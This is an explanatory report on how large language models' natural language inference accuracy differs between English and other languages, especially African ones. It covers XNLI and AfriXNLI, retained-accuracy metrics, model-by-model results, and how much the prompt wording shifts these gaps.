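# Accuracy gaps between languages when large language models do natural language inference

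## What is natural language inference, and how is it tested in many languages?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of taking one sentence (the premise) as true and deciding whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. These three answers are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. The task is called "recognising textual entailment" in older papers.

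Researchers use NLI to test how well a program understands language. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, favoured it because, unlike translation or dialogue, it requires little beyond understanding what the sentences mean. The programs tested today are mostly large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and write responses to users. They label pairs less accurately in some languages than in others. The accuracy gap for a language is accuracy in English minus accuracy in that language, in percentage points. What the gap means depends a good deal on how people made the test.

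### One premise, three hypotheses

Htet and Dras (2025), in *Myanmar XNLI*, print a typical set of items. The premise is "You don't have to stay there."

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| You can leave. | Entailment | Someone with no duty to stay is free to go. |
| You can go home if you want to. | Neutral | Home may or may not be one of the places open to the listener. |
| You need to stay in that exact spot! | Contradiction | Nobody can both have to stay and not have to. |

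The entailment label here depends on reading "can" as permission, since a person locked in a room may have no duty to stay and still be unable to leave. In NLI, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical person who read the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This is looser than the standard a logician might use, which requires the hypothesis to be true in every situation where the premise is true. Htet and Dras give the example that "It is raining" entails "You need an umbrella", which relies on common sense rather than proof. Entailment also runs in only one direction. "I like soccer" entails "I like sports", but not the reverse.

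This standard comes from the instructions given to annotators. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave crowdworkers a photo's caption without the photo and told them to rely on the caption and "what you know about the world". Each worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the example answers were that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction).

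The couch sentence is false only if "the pets" are the same two dogs at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues illustrated this difficulty with a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but are neutral if they describe different boats. If sentences were never assumed to describe the same event, almost nothing except sweeping general claims would produce a contradiction. If they were always assumed to, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would contradict one about having a sandwich for lunch. Tying each pair to a single photographed scene removed most of this problem.

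People disagree about the labels. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of their pairs. All five labels matched on 58% of these, and at least three matched on 98%. Agreement was weakest on neutral. Williams and colleagues got almost the same figures for MultiNLI, their collection of 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of written and spoken English. One MultiNLI pair has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. Three of the four additional workers chose neutral and one chose entailment. In both collections a single annotator matched the majority label about 89% of the time, so a model that scores 90% in English agrees with the majority about as often as one annotator does.

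### How XNLI carried the task into other languages

Most comparisons between languages are based on one test set, *XNLI*, which Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) built to have the same items in many languages. They first made new English items, because the labels of the MultiNLI test set were private. They took 250 sentences from each of MultiNLI's ten sources, which include telephone conversations, government websites, fundraising letters, magazine articles and fiction. Workers from the MultiNLI pool wrote three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label, which made 7,500 pairs. Four other workers then relabelled each pair, and the majority label became the official one.

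Professional translators put these pairs into 14 languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. They translated premises and hypotheses separately, so that details from a premise would not slip into its hypothesis. Conneau and colleagues copied each label from the English pair instead of relabelling the full set in the new languages. This assumes that translation preserves the relation between the two sentences, which it may not always do.

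They translated the pairs rather than collecting new ones in each language because speakers of different languages might have understood the writing instructions differently. The tests would then have differed for reasons unrelated to the models. Each new language would also have needed its own trained annotators. Because the translated tests contain the same items, accuracy in Thai can be compared directly with accuracy in German. *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (2021) reports 2,490 pairs per language for choosing settings (development) and 5,010 for the final test, with the three labels equally common. The training data consist of the 392,702 English pairs of MultiNLI and machine translations of them into the other 14 languages.

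### AfriXNLI and other extensions

Swahili was the only language of African origin in XNLI. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024), a set of three tests for African languages, added 15 more under the name AfriXNLI: Amharic, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Lingala, Luganda, Oromo, Sesotho, Shona, Twi, Wolof, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. AfriXNLI also includes the existing English, French and Swahili versions, for a total of 18 languages. Human translation is expensive, at $549.78 for 1,020 items in South Africa and $355.86 in Nigeria, so AfriXNLI is small. Each language has 450 development pairs and 600 test pairs, in equal numbers from each of the ten sources. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, confirmed that the English pairs come from XNLI, nearly all of them word for word.

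Most of the translators worked from English, but those for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof worked from French. A coordinator for each language reviewed the translations and corrected poor sentences before anyone was paid. Adelani and colleagues also scored translation quality automatically from 0 to 1. For about 13 of the languages, most sentences scored between 0.7 and 1, while Lingala, Twi and Wolof averaged around 0.5. These low scores are weak evidence of poor translation because the model that computes them was not trained on those three languages, which leaves the coordinators' review as the only real check.

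The labels in AfriXNLI are balanced, so a model that guesses, or gives the same answer every time, gets 33.3%. A score of 40% is therefore less than seven points better than guessing.

Other groups have extended XNLI in their own ways:

- For Basque, Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024), in *XNLIeu*, machine-translated the English pairs and hired professionals to correct the output. They also built 621 pairs from scratch, starting from sentences in Basque news.
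- For three Basque dialects, *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (2026) presents versions of the full XNLI test set that native speakers adapted by hand.
- For Burmese, Htet and Dras relied on community volunteers and other contributors for the translations, then had experts verify them.
- For eleven Indic languages, among them Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, *IndicXNLI* (2022) supplies machine translations of the English pairs.
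- For ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, among them Quechua, Guaraní and Nahuatl, Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues (2021), in *AmericasNLI*, had translators work from the Spanish version of XNLI, with about 750 test pairs per language.

Scores from these sets are harder to compare with each other than scores within XNLI. For example, Ebrahimi and colleagues used only the three sources that looked easiest to translate (face-to-face talk, letters and telephone calls), while AfriXNLI draws on all ten. A Quechua score and a Yoruba score therefore differ in the selection of items tested as well as the language.

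### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Papers on NLI report "zero-shot" results all the time, and the word covers two procedures that have little in common.

In zero-shot prompting, a researcher gives the model an instruction and a pair of sentences, with no solved examples in the prompt. One of the AfriXNLI prompts contains little more than the premise, the hypothesis, and the words "True, False, or Neither?" In a more formal prompt from *Bootstrapping Embeddings for Low Resource Languages* (2026), the model must answer 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral or 2 for contradiction. The researcher then takes the label from the model's reply or, where the software allows it, picks the label the model rates as most probable. Anything the model knows about the task comes from its earlier training, which the makers of commercial models mostly don't disclose.

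The older meaning of "zero-shot" comes from cross-lingual transfer. A researcher trains a model on many solved NLI pairs, usually from the English dataset MultiNLI, and then tests it in another language for which it was given zero solved examples. An early example is *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018), which uses a single classifier, with all its settings chosen on English data, to label the XNLI test in every language.

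The two procedures can give very different accuracy. Heredia and colleagues ran both on the same Basque pairs. XLM-RoBERTa large, a multilingual model with 561 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 81.1% after training on English NLI. Latxa, a model more than ten times that size with extra training on Basque text, reached 50.9% from a prompt alone. Both figures are called "zero-shot" accuracy in Basque. The 30-point gap mostly reflects the benefit of training on a few hundred thousand solved examples rather than anything about Basque.

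Adelani and colleagues use "zero-shot" for both cross-lingual transfer and prompting in one paper, so a reader has to check which procedure produced each number. In cross-lingual transfer, the gap measures how well training in English carries over to other languages. In zero-shot prompting, the model may have had no such training, and the gap measures how much worse it does on the same request when the sentences are in another language.

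### Resource level, script and family

Researchers who report a gap usually call the weaker language "low-resource", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) sorts the definitions in research papers into four kinds, which concern political and financial history, human and digital resources, artifacts such as datasets and grammars, and a community's say in the technology for its language. For comparing accuracies, it is more useful to define a language's resource level narrowly, as the amount of text and of labelled data that exists for it in usable digital form. That level can change, and *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) cites Arabic as a language that people once described as low-resourced and that may no longer be so.

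The best-known scale comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used the number of Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for the amount of unlabelled text. They then sorted languages into six classes, from 0 (virtually no data of either kind) to 5 (plenty of both). Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, 88% of those they counted, and class 5 holds seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's class. The paper compares two official languages, one with 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 items in the catalogues, and another with 18 million native speakers but only 5,500 articles and two items.

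Many later papers group the six classes into three. *Aya Dataset* (2024), for example, treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, 3 as middle and 4 to 5 as high. *Aya Model* (2024), from the same project, uses such a scheme and rates Basque as high-resource, although Heredia and colleagues call it low-resource. *ABAQUS* (2026) gives each language a continuous score based on six kinds of resource instead of a class.

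The other usual measure is a language's share of the text on the web, where much of the training text comes from. This share depends heavily on what is counted. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates that English makes up about 20% of web pages. For language models, the closest measure is a language's share of a web crawl like those developers train on. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* counted 122 languages with shares below 0.1% each in one 2026 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software guesses the main language of each page to calculate these shares, so a few wrong guesses can matter for a rare language.

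The amount of web text also varies between languages in the same class. Joshi and colleagues put both Swahili and Amharic in class 2, but Adelani and colleagues list 2,400 megabytes of Swahili and 509 of Amharic in MADLAD, a corpus of web text. English has about 9 million megabytes.

Explanations of the gaps also often refer to a language's script and family. A script is a writing system, such as Latin or Devanagari, and a language family is a group of languages that descend from a common ancestor. Languages can share one without sharing the other. The table in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) shows that Persian has the same script as Arabic but belongs to the same family as Hindi, which uses a different script. Resource level is a third property, and it doesn't reliably follow either script or family.

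| Language | Script | Family | Resource class |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | Indo-European | 5 |
| Arabic | Arabic | Afro-Asiatic (Semitic) | 4 or 5 |
| Amharic | Ge'ez | Afro-Asiatic (Semitic) | 2 |
| Swahili | Latin | Niger-Congo (Bantu) | 2 |

Amharic is related to Arabic but has its own script and far fewer resources. Swahili is in the same resource class as Amharic and uses the same script as English, but it belongs to a different language family from both. Because Amharic differs from English in family, script and resources, a low Amharic score alone isn't enough to identify which difference caused it.

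The properties also affect one another. Htet and Dras describe how people wrote Burmese online in several non-standard encodings before the Unicode standard for its script became common, which left much text of uneven quality and few good datasets. The script is therefore part of the reason Burmese is low-resource.

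## How large are the accuracy gaps, and are they shrinking?

In 2024 the best prompted model labelled about nine in ten English AfriXNLI pairs correctly, but fewer than two in three pairs in African languages. Some later models have narrowed this gap. How much it has narrowed depends on the model and partly on the measure used.

The accuracy gap (English accuracy minus accuracy in the other language, the target) is zero for a model that guesses, because it scores 33.3% in every language. A small gap can therefore mean that a model copes well with a language, or that it is bad at NLI in English too. Retained accuracy separates these cases by counting only what a model scores above chance:

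retained accuracy = (target accuracy − chance) ÷ (English accuracy − chance)

Adelani and colleagues prompted several models with AfriXNLI. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 64.3% over the 16 African languages and scored 89.2% in English, a gap of 24.9 points. Its retained accuracy is (64.3 − 33.3) ÷ (89.2 − 33.3), or 55%.

| Model | English (%) | African average (%) | Gap (points) | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
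| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 64.3 | 24.9 | 55% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67.8 | 42.8 | 25.0 | 28% |
| LLaMa 3.1 70B | 57.3 | 38.0 | 19.3 | 20% |
| Aya-101 | 67.0 | 51.5 | 15.5 | 54% |

GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 27B have the same gap, but GPT-4o keeps twice as much of its English ability in African languages. Meta's LLaMa 3.1 70B has a smaller gap than either but keeps the least, since its average accuracy in those languages is less than five points better than guessing. The share a model keeps can also mislead. Aya-101, a 13-billion-parameter model built to cover 101 languages, scores 13 points lower than GPT-4o in African languages but keeps almost the same share, because its English accuracy is also lower.

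These are all 2024 models, and each score comes from whichever of five prompts worked best for that model.

### AfriXNLI language by language

The next table gives GPT-4o's results for each language, with two other systems for comparison. AfroXLMR-76L is an encoder, a type of model that labels text instead of generating a reply.

| Language | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o gap | GPT-4o retained | AfroXLMR-76L (%) | LLaMa 3.1 70B (%) |
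|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.2 | – | – | 88.2 | 57.3 |
| French | 82.3 | 6.9 | 88% | 83.3 | 50.7 |
| Hausa | 75.2 | 14.0 | 75% | 73.3 | 42.8 |
| Xhosa | 72.0 | 17.2 | 69% | 73.0 | 39.3 |
| Amharic | 71.8 | 17.4 | 69% | 78.5 | 43.2 |
| Sesotho | 71.8 | 17.4 | 69% | 70.8 | 38.3 |
| Swahili | 71.5 | 17.7 | 68% | 73.3 | 44.0 |
| Shona | 71.3 | 17.9 | 68% | 70.8 | 35.5 |
| Oromo | 71.2 | 18.0 | 68% | 69.3 | 34.7 |
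| Luganda | 69.8 | 19.4 | 65% | 68.0 | 37.5 |
| Igbo | 68.2 | 21.0 | 62% | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Kinyarwanda | 68.0 | 21.2 | 62% | 65.8 | 36.5 |
| Zulu | 67.5 | 21.7 | 61% | 72.5 | 37.0 |
| Yoruba | 64.5 | 24.7 | 56% | 63.2 | 39.0 |
| Twi | 55.8 | 33.4 | 40% | 59.5 | 36.0 |
| Wolof | 52.7 | 36.5 | 35% | 51.8 | 34.7 |
| Ewe | 45.0 | 44.2 | 21% | 58.3 | 34.3 |
| Lingala | 32.7 | 56.5 | −1% | 33.3 | 32.8 |

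GPT-4o's gap averages 24.9 points across these languages, but only Yoruba's gap is close to that average. Eleven languages have gaps between 14 and 22 points, while Twi, Wolof and Ewe have gaps of 33 to 44. Every system scores at chance on Lingala, which suggests a fault in the Lingala items. Excluding Lingala raises GPT-4o's African average to 66.4% and its retained accuracy to 59%.

LLaMa's average obscures that it scores within three points of chance in the three weak languages, Twi, Wolof and Ewe, and also in Shona and Oromo. GPT-4o gets about 71% in Shona and Oromo, and does about as well in Oromo as in Swahili.

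### Prompted models against trained encoders

AfroXLMR-76L has 559 million parameters, far fewer than the models above, yet it averages 65.7%, which is 1.4 points higher than GPT-4o. Its developers trained it on text in every AfriXNLI language. Adelani and colleagues then trained it on about 400,000 English NLI pairs before testing it in the other languages, while GPT-4o's prompt contained no solved examples. More than half of AfroXLMR-76L's lead comes from Ewe, and the two models are within a few points of each other in most other languages.

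Training on the languages being tested seems to be essential. Adelani and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better than multilingual encoders that had not been trained on some of the African languages. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for 64 African languages, reports 61.4% on AfriXNLI for AfroXLMR, a related encoder, which is about three points below GPT-4o.

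This near-tie is unusual. Across all the AfroBench tasks with training data, the trained models led the best prompted model by about 11.5 points. In intent classification, where a model picks which of 40 kinds of request a user is making, AfroXLMR scored 93.7% and GPT-4o 74.0%. The gap is probably smaller on AfriXNLI because it has no training pairs of its own, so an encoder has to learn the task from English and apply it to the other languages.

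### The languages of XNLI

Encoders have a longer history than large language models on the original XNLI test, which covers better-resourced languages. Htet and Dras reproduce scores for XLM, an early multilingual encoder that reached 83.2% in English and 76.7% in French when trained on English NLI. Its successor, XLM-R, improved greatly in Swahili and Urdu, and a later encoder, mDeBERTa, beat XLM-R in every XNLI language. Despite these gains, Htet and Dras still describe a considerable gap between high- and low-resource languages.

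The 2023 MEGA study, an early broad comparison of prompted models, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on 16 datasets. By Ojo and colleagues' count, it covered 11 African languages, mainly on part-of-speech tagging and finding names in text. Most of the languages in AfriXNLI therefore have no NLI baseline from that period.

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026) reports newer XNLI scores, although they are for a small model from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper's method adjusts a model's internal activity to suit a language, but the table below shows the scores without that adjustment. Each prompt contained six solved examples, so this is not zero-shot prompting. The examples were in English in one condition and in the language of the test pair in the other.

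| Language | English examples (%) | Same-language examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| French | 67.4 | 71.3 |
| Spanish | 66.8 | 67.4 |
| German | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| Vietnamese | 64.1 | 68.9 |
| Arabic | 62.6 | 63.8 |
| Turkish | 62.3 | 65.6 |
| Hindi | 61.4 | 62.0 |
| Chinese | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| Thai | 59.9 | 70.7 |
| Russian | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| Bulgarian | 56.3 | 66.2 |
| Urdu | 55.1 | 57.2 |
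| Swahili | 52.4 | 56.9 |

Kirtane and Huang give no English score, so neither the gap with English nor retained accuracy can be calculated. Among the languages they do report, Swahili and Urdu have the lowest accuracy in both columns, and with English examples Swahili scores 16 points below Greek.

The order of the languages in between is less reliable. It puts Greek ahead of French and Spanish, and Russian behind Hindi. Each percentage is based on 334 test pairs, a small part of the XNLI test set, so a difference of two or three points means little. Changing the language of the examples also changes the Bulgarian and Thai scores by about ten points each. The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of language here. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of about the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 74.8% over the same 14 languages with English examples, 13 points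 above Llama.

### Changes between 2024 and 2025

AfroBench-Lite, a cheaper version of AfroBench, lets researchers compare successive models on the same NLI pairs. It uses AfriXNLI in 14 African languages, leaving out Ewe and Twi. Dropping those two raises GPT-4o's African average from 64.3% to 66.3% and narrows its gap by two points, so scores from AfroBench-Lite and the full AfriXNLI should not go into the same trend line.

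The table pairs older models with successors from around early 2025. Ojo and colleagues report the older models' scores, and the successors' scores appear in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | English (%) | 14 African languages (%) | Gap (points) | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 66.3 | 22.9 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.5 | 67.5 | 21.0 | 62% |
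| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.5 | 63.6 | 24.9 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.0 | 66.5 | 20.5 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67.8 | 43.7 | 24.1 | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.5 | 51.2 | 14.3 | 56% |

The gap narrowed slightly between OpenAI's models: GPT-4.1 is 1.2 points better than GPT-4o in African languages and 0.7 points worse in English. Google's Gemini models improved a little more. Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, improved much more. At the same size, the newer version gained 7.5 points in African languages and nearly doubled its retained accuracy, though its absolute accuracy is still far below GPT-4.1's.

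The stronger models already score 87% to 89% in English, close to the level of a single human annotator, so their English accuracy has little room to rise. Further gains in African languages should therefore shrink the gap by nearly the same amount.

One result in the same set shows why ranking models by either measure can mislead. Meta's LLaMa 4 scored 49.2% in English and 45.5% in African languages, a gap of 3.7 points and a retained accuracy of 77%, better than any model in the table. But it also scored only 11.2% in English on a four-option knowledge test, where guessing would give 25%. When a capable model scores that far below chance, it is more likely to be giving answers the scoring software can't read than wrong answers. Its NLI scores may have the same problem. Retained accuracy is also unstable when English accuracy is this close to chance, because the calculation divides by a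 small number.

### Further training on African text

Developers can also continue training an open model on text in the languages it handles badly. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with about 26 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). The text covered 20 African languages, along with English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to limit the loss of what the models had already learned. The researchers added code, mathematics and machine-translated documents.

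The models were then tested on AfriXNLI, with five solved examples in each prompt. AfriXNLI includes eleven of the languages the models had been trained on.

| Model | English, before → after (%) | 11 African languages, before → after (%) | Gap, before → after | Retained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 62.8 → 60.7 | 38.2 → 46.0 | 24.6 → 14.7 | 17% → 46% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 66.1 → 60.6 | 43.2 → 49.0 | 22.9 → 11.6 | 30% → 58% |
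| Gemma 3 12B | 58.1 → 54.2 | 44.0 → 44.6 | 14.1 → 9.6 | 43% → 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 → 43.8 | 37.9 → 37.4 | 14.9 → 6.4 | 24% → 39% |

By both measures, all four models became more equal across languages, but only the two Qwen models became much better at NLI in African languages. Llama's gap shrank by more than half because its English accuracy fell by nine points, while its accuracy in African languages fell slightly. Even for Qwen 3 14B, about half of the reduction comes from lower English accuracy. A shrinking gap is an improvement only if accuracy in the target language is rising, so researchers need to report both accuracies alongside any gap.

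Retraining improved Qwen 3 14B in all eleven languages in the training text, with gains ranging from 2.3 points in Swahili to 8.3 in Shona. Among the languages left out of that text, Luganda gained 4.5 points, while Ewe, Twi and Wolof each lost about a point. The retrained model scored 49.0% in the eleven languages, still 21 points below what GPT-4o scored in them without any solved examples.

Small gains in these results are unreliable because scores can vary with the testing software. Yu and colleagues ran some tests with two software packages, and the original Gemma 3 12B scored 39.8% on the African pairs with one and 44.0% with the other. The retrained version scored 44.6% with both. Training on African text therefore appears to add 4.8 points with the first package but only 0.6 with the second.

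More training text also helped NLI less than it helped other tasks. In a later experiment with a smaller Qwen model, Yu and colleagues extended the training text to 50 African languages. In the five added languages that AfroBench-Lite's tasks cover, accuracy rose from 32% to 61% on intent classification, but only from 33.7% to 36.3% on AfriXNLI. Lingala, one of the five, pulls the AfriXNLI figure down.

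### GPT-5.2 on a neighbouring task

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 are well over a year old by late 2026. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a later model, GPT-5.2, on a fact-checking test that closely resembles NLI. Models were given a claim, a document, and the sentences in the document that bear on the claim. They had to say whether the text supports the claim, refutes it, or doesn't contain enough information. These answers correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral, with a document in place of the premise.

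The test has two parts. For the health part, annotators wrote claims in English about World Health Organization articles, and translators put the articles and claims into ten African languages. For the culture and news part, annotators worked from Wikipedia and news articles in each language, so every language has its own claims. The scores below are for GPT-5.2 with a single prompt and no solved examples.

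| Language | Health: same claims (%) | Culture and news: different claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.2 | 97.5 |
| Swahili | 82.5 | 71.2 |
| Amharic | 81.0 | 89.7 |
| Shona | 80.8 | 85.4 |
| Igbo | 79.5 | 84.2 |
| Oromo | 78.7 | 80.2 |
| Yoruba | 78.5 | 82.8 |
| Hausa | 78.2 | 86.5 |
| Zulu | 77.4 | 82.0 |
| Twi | 75.6 | 78.0 |
| Wolof | 73.9 | 79.2 |
| African average | 78.6 | 81.9 |

GPT-5.2 has a gap of 15.6 points on culture and news but only 4.6 points on health, where it keeps 91% of its above-chance English accuracy. The health figure is the better guide to differences between languages because the health claims are the same in each language. On culture and news, some of the gap could come from the English claims being easier. The Swahili results also suggest this, since Swahili has the highest accuracy of the African languages on health and the lowest on culture and news. That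 reversal is hard to explain by how well GPT-5.2 reads Swahili.

AfrIFact may still be easier than NLI in one respect, because a model that misreads a passage about a common disease can sometimes label the claim correctly from what it already knows. Azime and colleagues suspect that models rely on such knowledge, since pointing out the relevant sentences often made little difference to accuracy.

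Gemma 3 27B was evaluated on both tests, which allows a rough comparison between them. It kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy on AfroBench-Lite's NLI pairs and 49% on the AfrIFact health claims, so the health claims don't seem to understate the gap for African languages in general. GPT-4.1 was only slightly ahead of Gemma on the NLI pairs, at 62%, whereas GPT-5.2 is far ahead of Gemma on the health claims. The comparison relies on a single model, and the tests cover somewhat different sets of languages, but it suggests that the strongest models have closed much of the gap on this kind of judgement since GPT-4.1.

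## Which labels do models get wrong, and how much does the prompt decide?

Accuracy shows how many answers are wrong, but not which labels the model confuses. This matters when comparing languages because a model that can't read a language tends to give nearly every pair the same label instead of guessing at random, and both behaviours give the same accuracy on a balanced test. The wording of the prompt affects which label a model favours and can also change the accuracy gap between languages by more than 20 points.

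### What accuracy leaves out

A confusion matrix counts how often a model gives each answer for each correct label. The one below uses invented numbers for a model that answers "neutral" to most of 300 pairs, 100 per label, in a language it handles poorly.

| Correct label | Answered entailment | Answered neutral | Answered contradiction | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 12 | 84 | 4 | 12% |
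| Neutral | 4 | 92 | 4 | 92% |
| Contradiction | 4 | 84 | 12 | 12% |
| All answers | 20 | 260 | 20 | |

The model gets 12 + 92 + 12 = 116 pairs right, for an accuracy of 38.7%. Recall is the share of pairs with a given label that the model labels correctly. On a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the three recalls, so a model that got about 39% of each label right would have the same accuracy.

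Precision is the share of a model's answers with a given label that are correct. It is 92 ÷ 260, or 35%, for neutral and 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, for the other two labels. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives F1 scores of 51.1% for neutral and 20% each for entailment and contradiction. Their average, called macro-F1, is 30.4%, well below the accuracy. A model that always gave the same label would have an accuracy of 33.3% and a macro-F1 of 16.7%, whereas random guessing would score about 33% on both. Macro-F1 therefore clearly reveals a complete collapse onto one label, but it can miss a milder bias.

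### Too many neutral answers

*Better to Ask in English* (Dey, Tarannum and colleagues, 2024) reports precision and recall for each label on XNLI in English, Hindi and Urdu, and on a machine-translated version in Bangla. The table shows GPT-4's results with instructions written by a native speaker of each language.

| Language | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) | Entailment recall (%) | Neutral recall (%) | Contradiction recall (%) | Neutral precision (%) |
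|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.7 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 83.9 | 89.4 | 80.0 |
| Hindi | 71.5 | 72.0 | 60.2 | 85.7 | 68.6 | 56.7 |
| Bangla | 68.7 | 69.1 | 54.5 | 89.3 | 62.4 | 53.5 |
| Urdu | 65.1 | 64.8 | 52.5 | 62.8 | 79.9 | 56.3 |

GPT-4 recognises neutral pairs slightly more often in Hindi and Bangla than in English, so the accuracy gap comes entirely from entailment and contradiction pairs. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled about 56% of the Bangla pairs neutral, compared with 35% of the English ones. The mistake is understandable, since someone who understands only part of two sentences may see no clear connection between them. Macro-F1 doesn't reveal this bias, because in Bangla it is slightly higher than accuracy.

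Whether Urdu looks like an exception depends on the prompt. When Dey and colleagues replaced the native speaker's instruction with one translated from English, GPT-4's recall rose from 62.8% to 80.1% on neutral pairs and fell from 79.9% to 64.9% on contradictions. This reversed which label GPT-4 handled best in Urdu, but accuracy alone would not have revealed the reversal because it changed by only 1.4 points.

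Neutral was also the label most affected by a clumsy instruction in English. In one English version, machine-translated from Urdu, the instruction was to classify "'premise', or 'hypothesis'", as though the model should label one of the sentences instead of the relation between them. With this wording, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 82.4%. Neutral recall dropped by 18 points, while recall for the other two labels rose slightly.

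Smaller models can have trouble with neutral too. *From Script to Semantics* (Tiwari, Oko-odion and Nwokocha, 2026) tested two open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, on the Swahili, Yoruba and Hausa parts of AfriXNLI, with no solved examples or step-by-step reasoning. It compared five prompting strategies: a plain prompt, prompts that took account of the script, prompts specific to the language, "contrastive" prompts, and prompts built around label words in the language itself. In some combinations, performance on the neutral class collapsed and the models' answers were heavily skewed. Contrastive prompting gave the most reliable gains across languages and models, with better balance between the labels.

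A 2026 study of Farsi tested six models with eight prompts and again found that neutral was the least stable label. The models' answers also changed with the order of the premise and hypothesis. In pairs written from scratch in Hebrew, however, contradiction causes particular difficulty, so neutral is not the hardest label everywhere.

### One model, five gaps

Adelani and colleagues tested most of their models on AfriXNLI with five prompt templates, all written in English. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o.

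| Template | Main feature | English (%) | African average (%) | Gap (points) | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends "Is it entailment, contradiction, or neutral?" | 58.5 | 43.6 | 14.9 | 41% |
| 2 | Ends "True, False, or Neither? Answer:" | 66.5 | 44.9 | 21.6 | 35% |
| 3 | Begins "Given the following premise and hypothesis in English" | 86.2 | 54.2 | 32.0 | 40% |
| 4 | Begins "You are an expert in Natural Language Inference" | 58.5 | 51.5 | 7.0 | 72% |
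| 5 | Offers "true", "false" or "inconclusive" | 77.3 | 50.9 | 26.4 | 40% |

On the same pairs, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy gap between English and African languages is 7 points with template 4 and 32 with template 3. Template 3 has the widest gap but also the highest accuracy, both in English and in the African languages. The gap is smaller with template 4 mainly because the English score is 28 points lower. In Oromo, GPT-4o-mini scores about 61% with either template, which is 25 points below English with template 3 and 2.5 points above English with template 4.

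A poor prompt can shrink the gap even if it does equal harm in every language. Suppose it replaces a share *f* of the model's answers with answers unrelated to the sentences. A third of those will be right by luck, so

new accuracy = (1 − *f*) × old accuracy + *f* × 33.3%

The last term is the same for every language, so it cancels from the difference between two accuracies. If *f* is one half, the gap halves. Retained accuracy stays the same, because the above-chance scores in English and in the other language shrink by the same factor.

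This simple model fits templates 1, 3 and 5 well. The gap ranges from 15 to 32 points across them, but retained accuracy stays at 40% or 41%. Retained accuracy is therefore the better measure when a prompt scrambles some of the answers in every language.

It doesn't help with template 4, which lowers scores in English and French much more than in most African languages. With that template, GPT-4o-mini scores between 51% and 61% in 15 of the 18 languages, including English and French. This may be because the model almost stopped using one label. If it got 88% of entailments and contradictions right but no neutral pairs, it would score 58.7%, very close to its actual English score. Adelani and colleagues don't report recall for each label, so this is a guess, but a confusion matrix would show whether it's right.

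Other models' gaps also depend on the template, and in different ways.

| Model | Gap, template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Template 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.2 | 24.7 | 24.9 | 13.1 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 21.6 | 32.0 | 7.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 9.3 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 16.0 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.3 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 29.6 | 23.6 |

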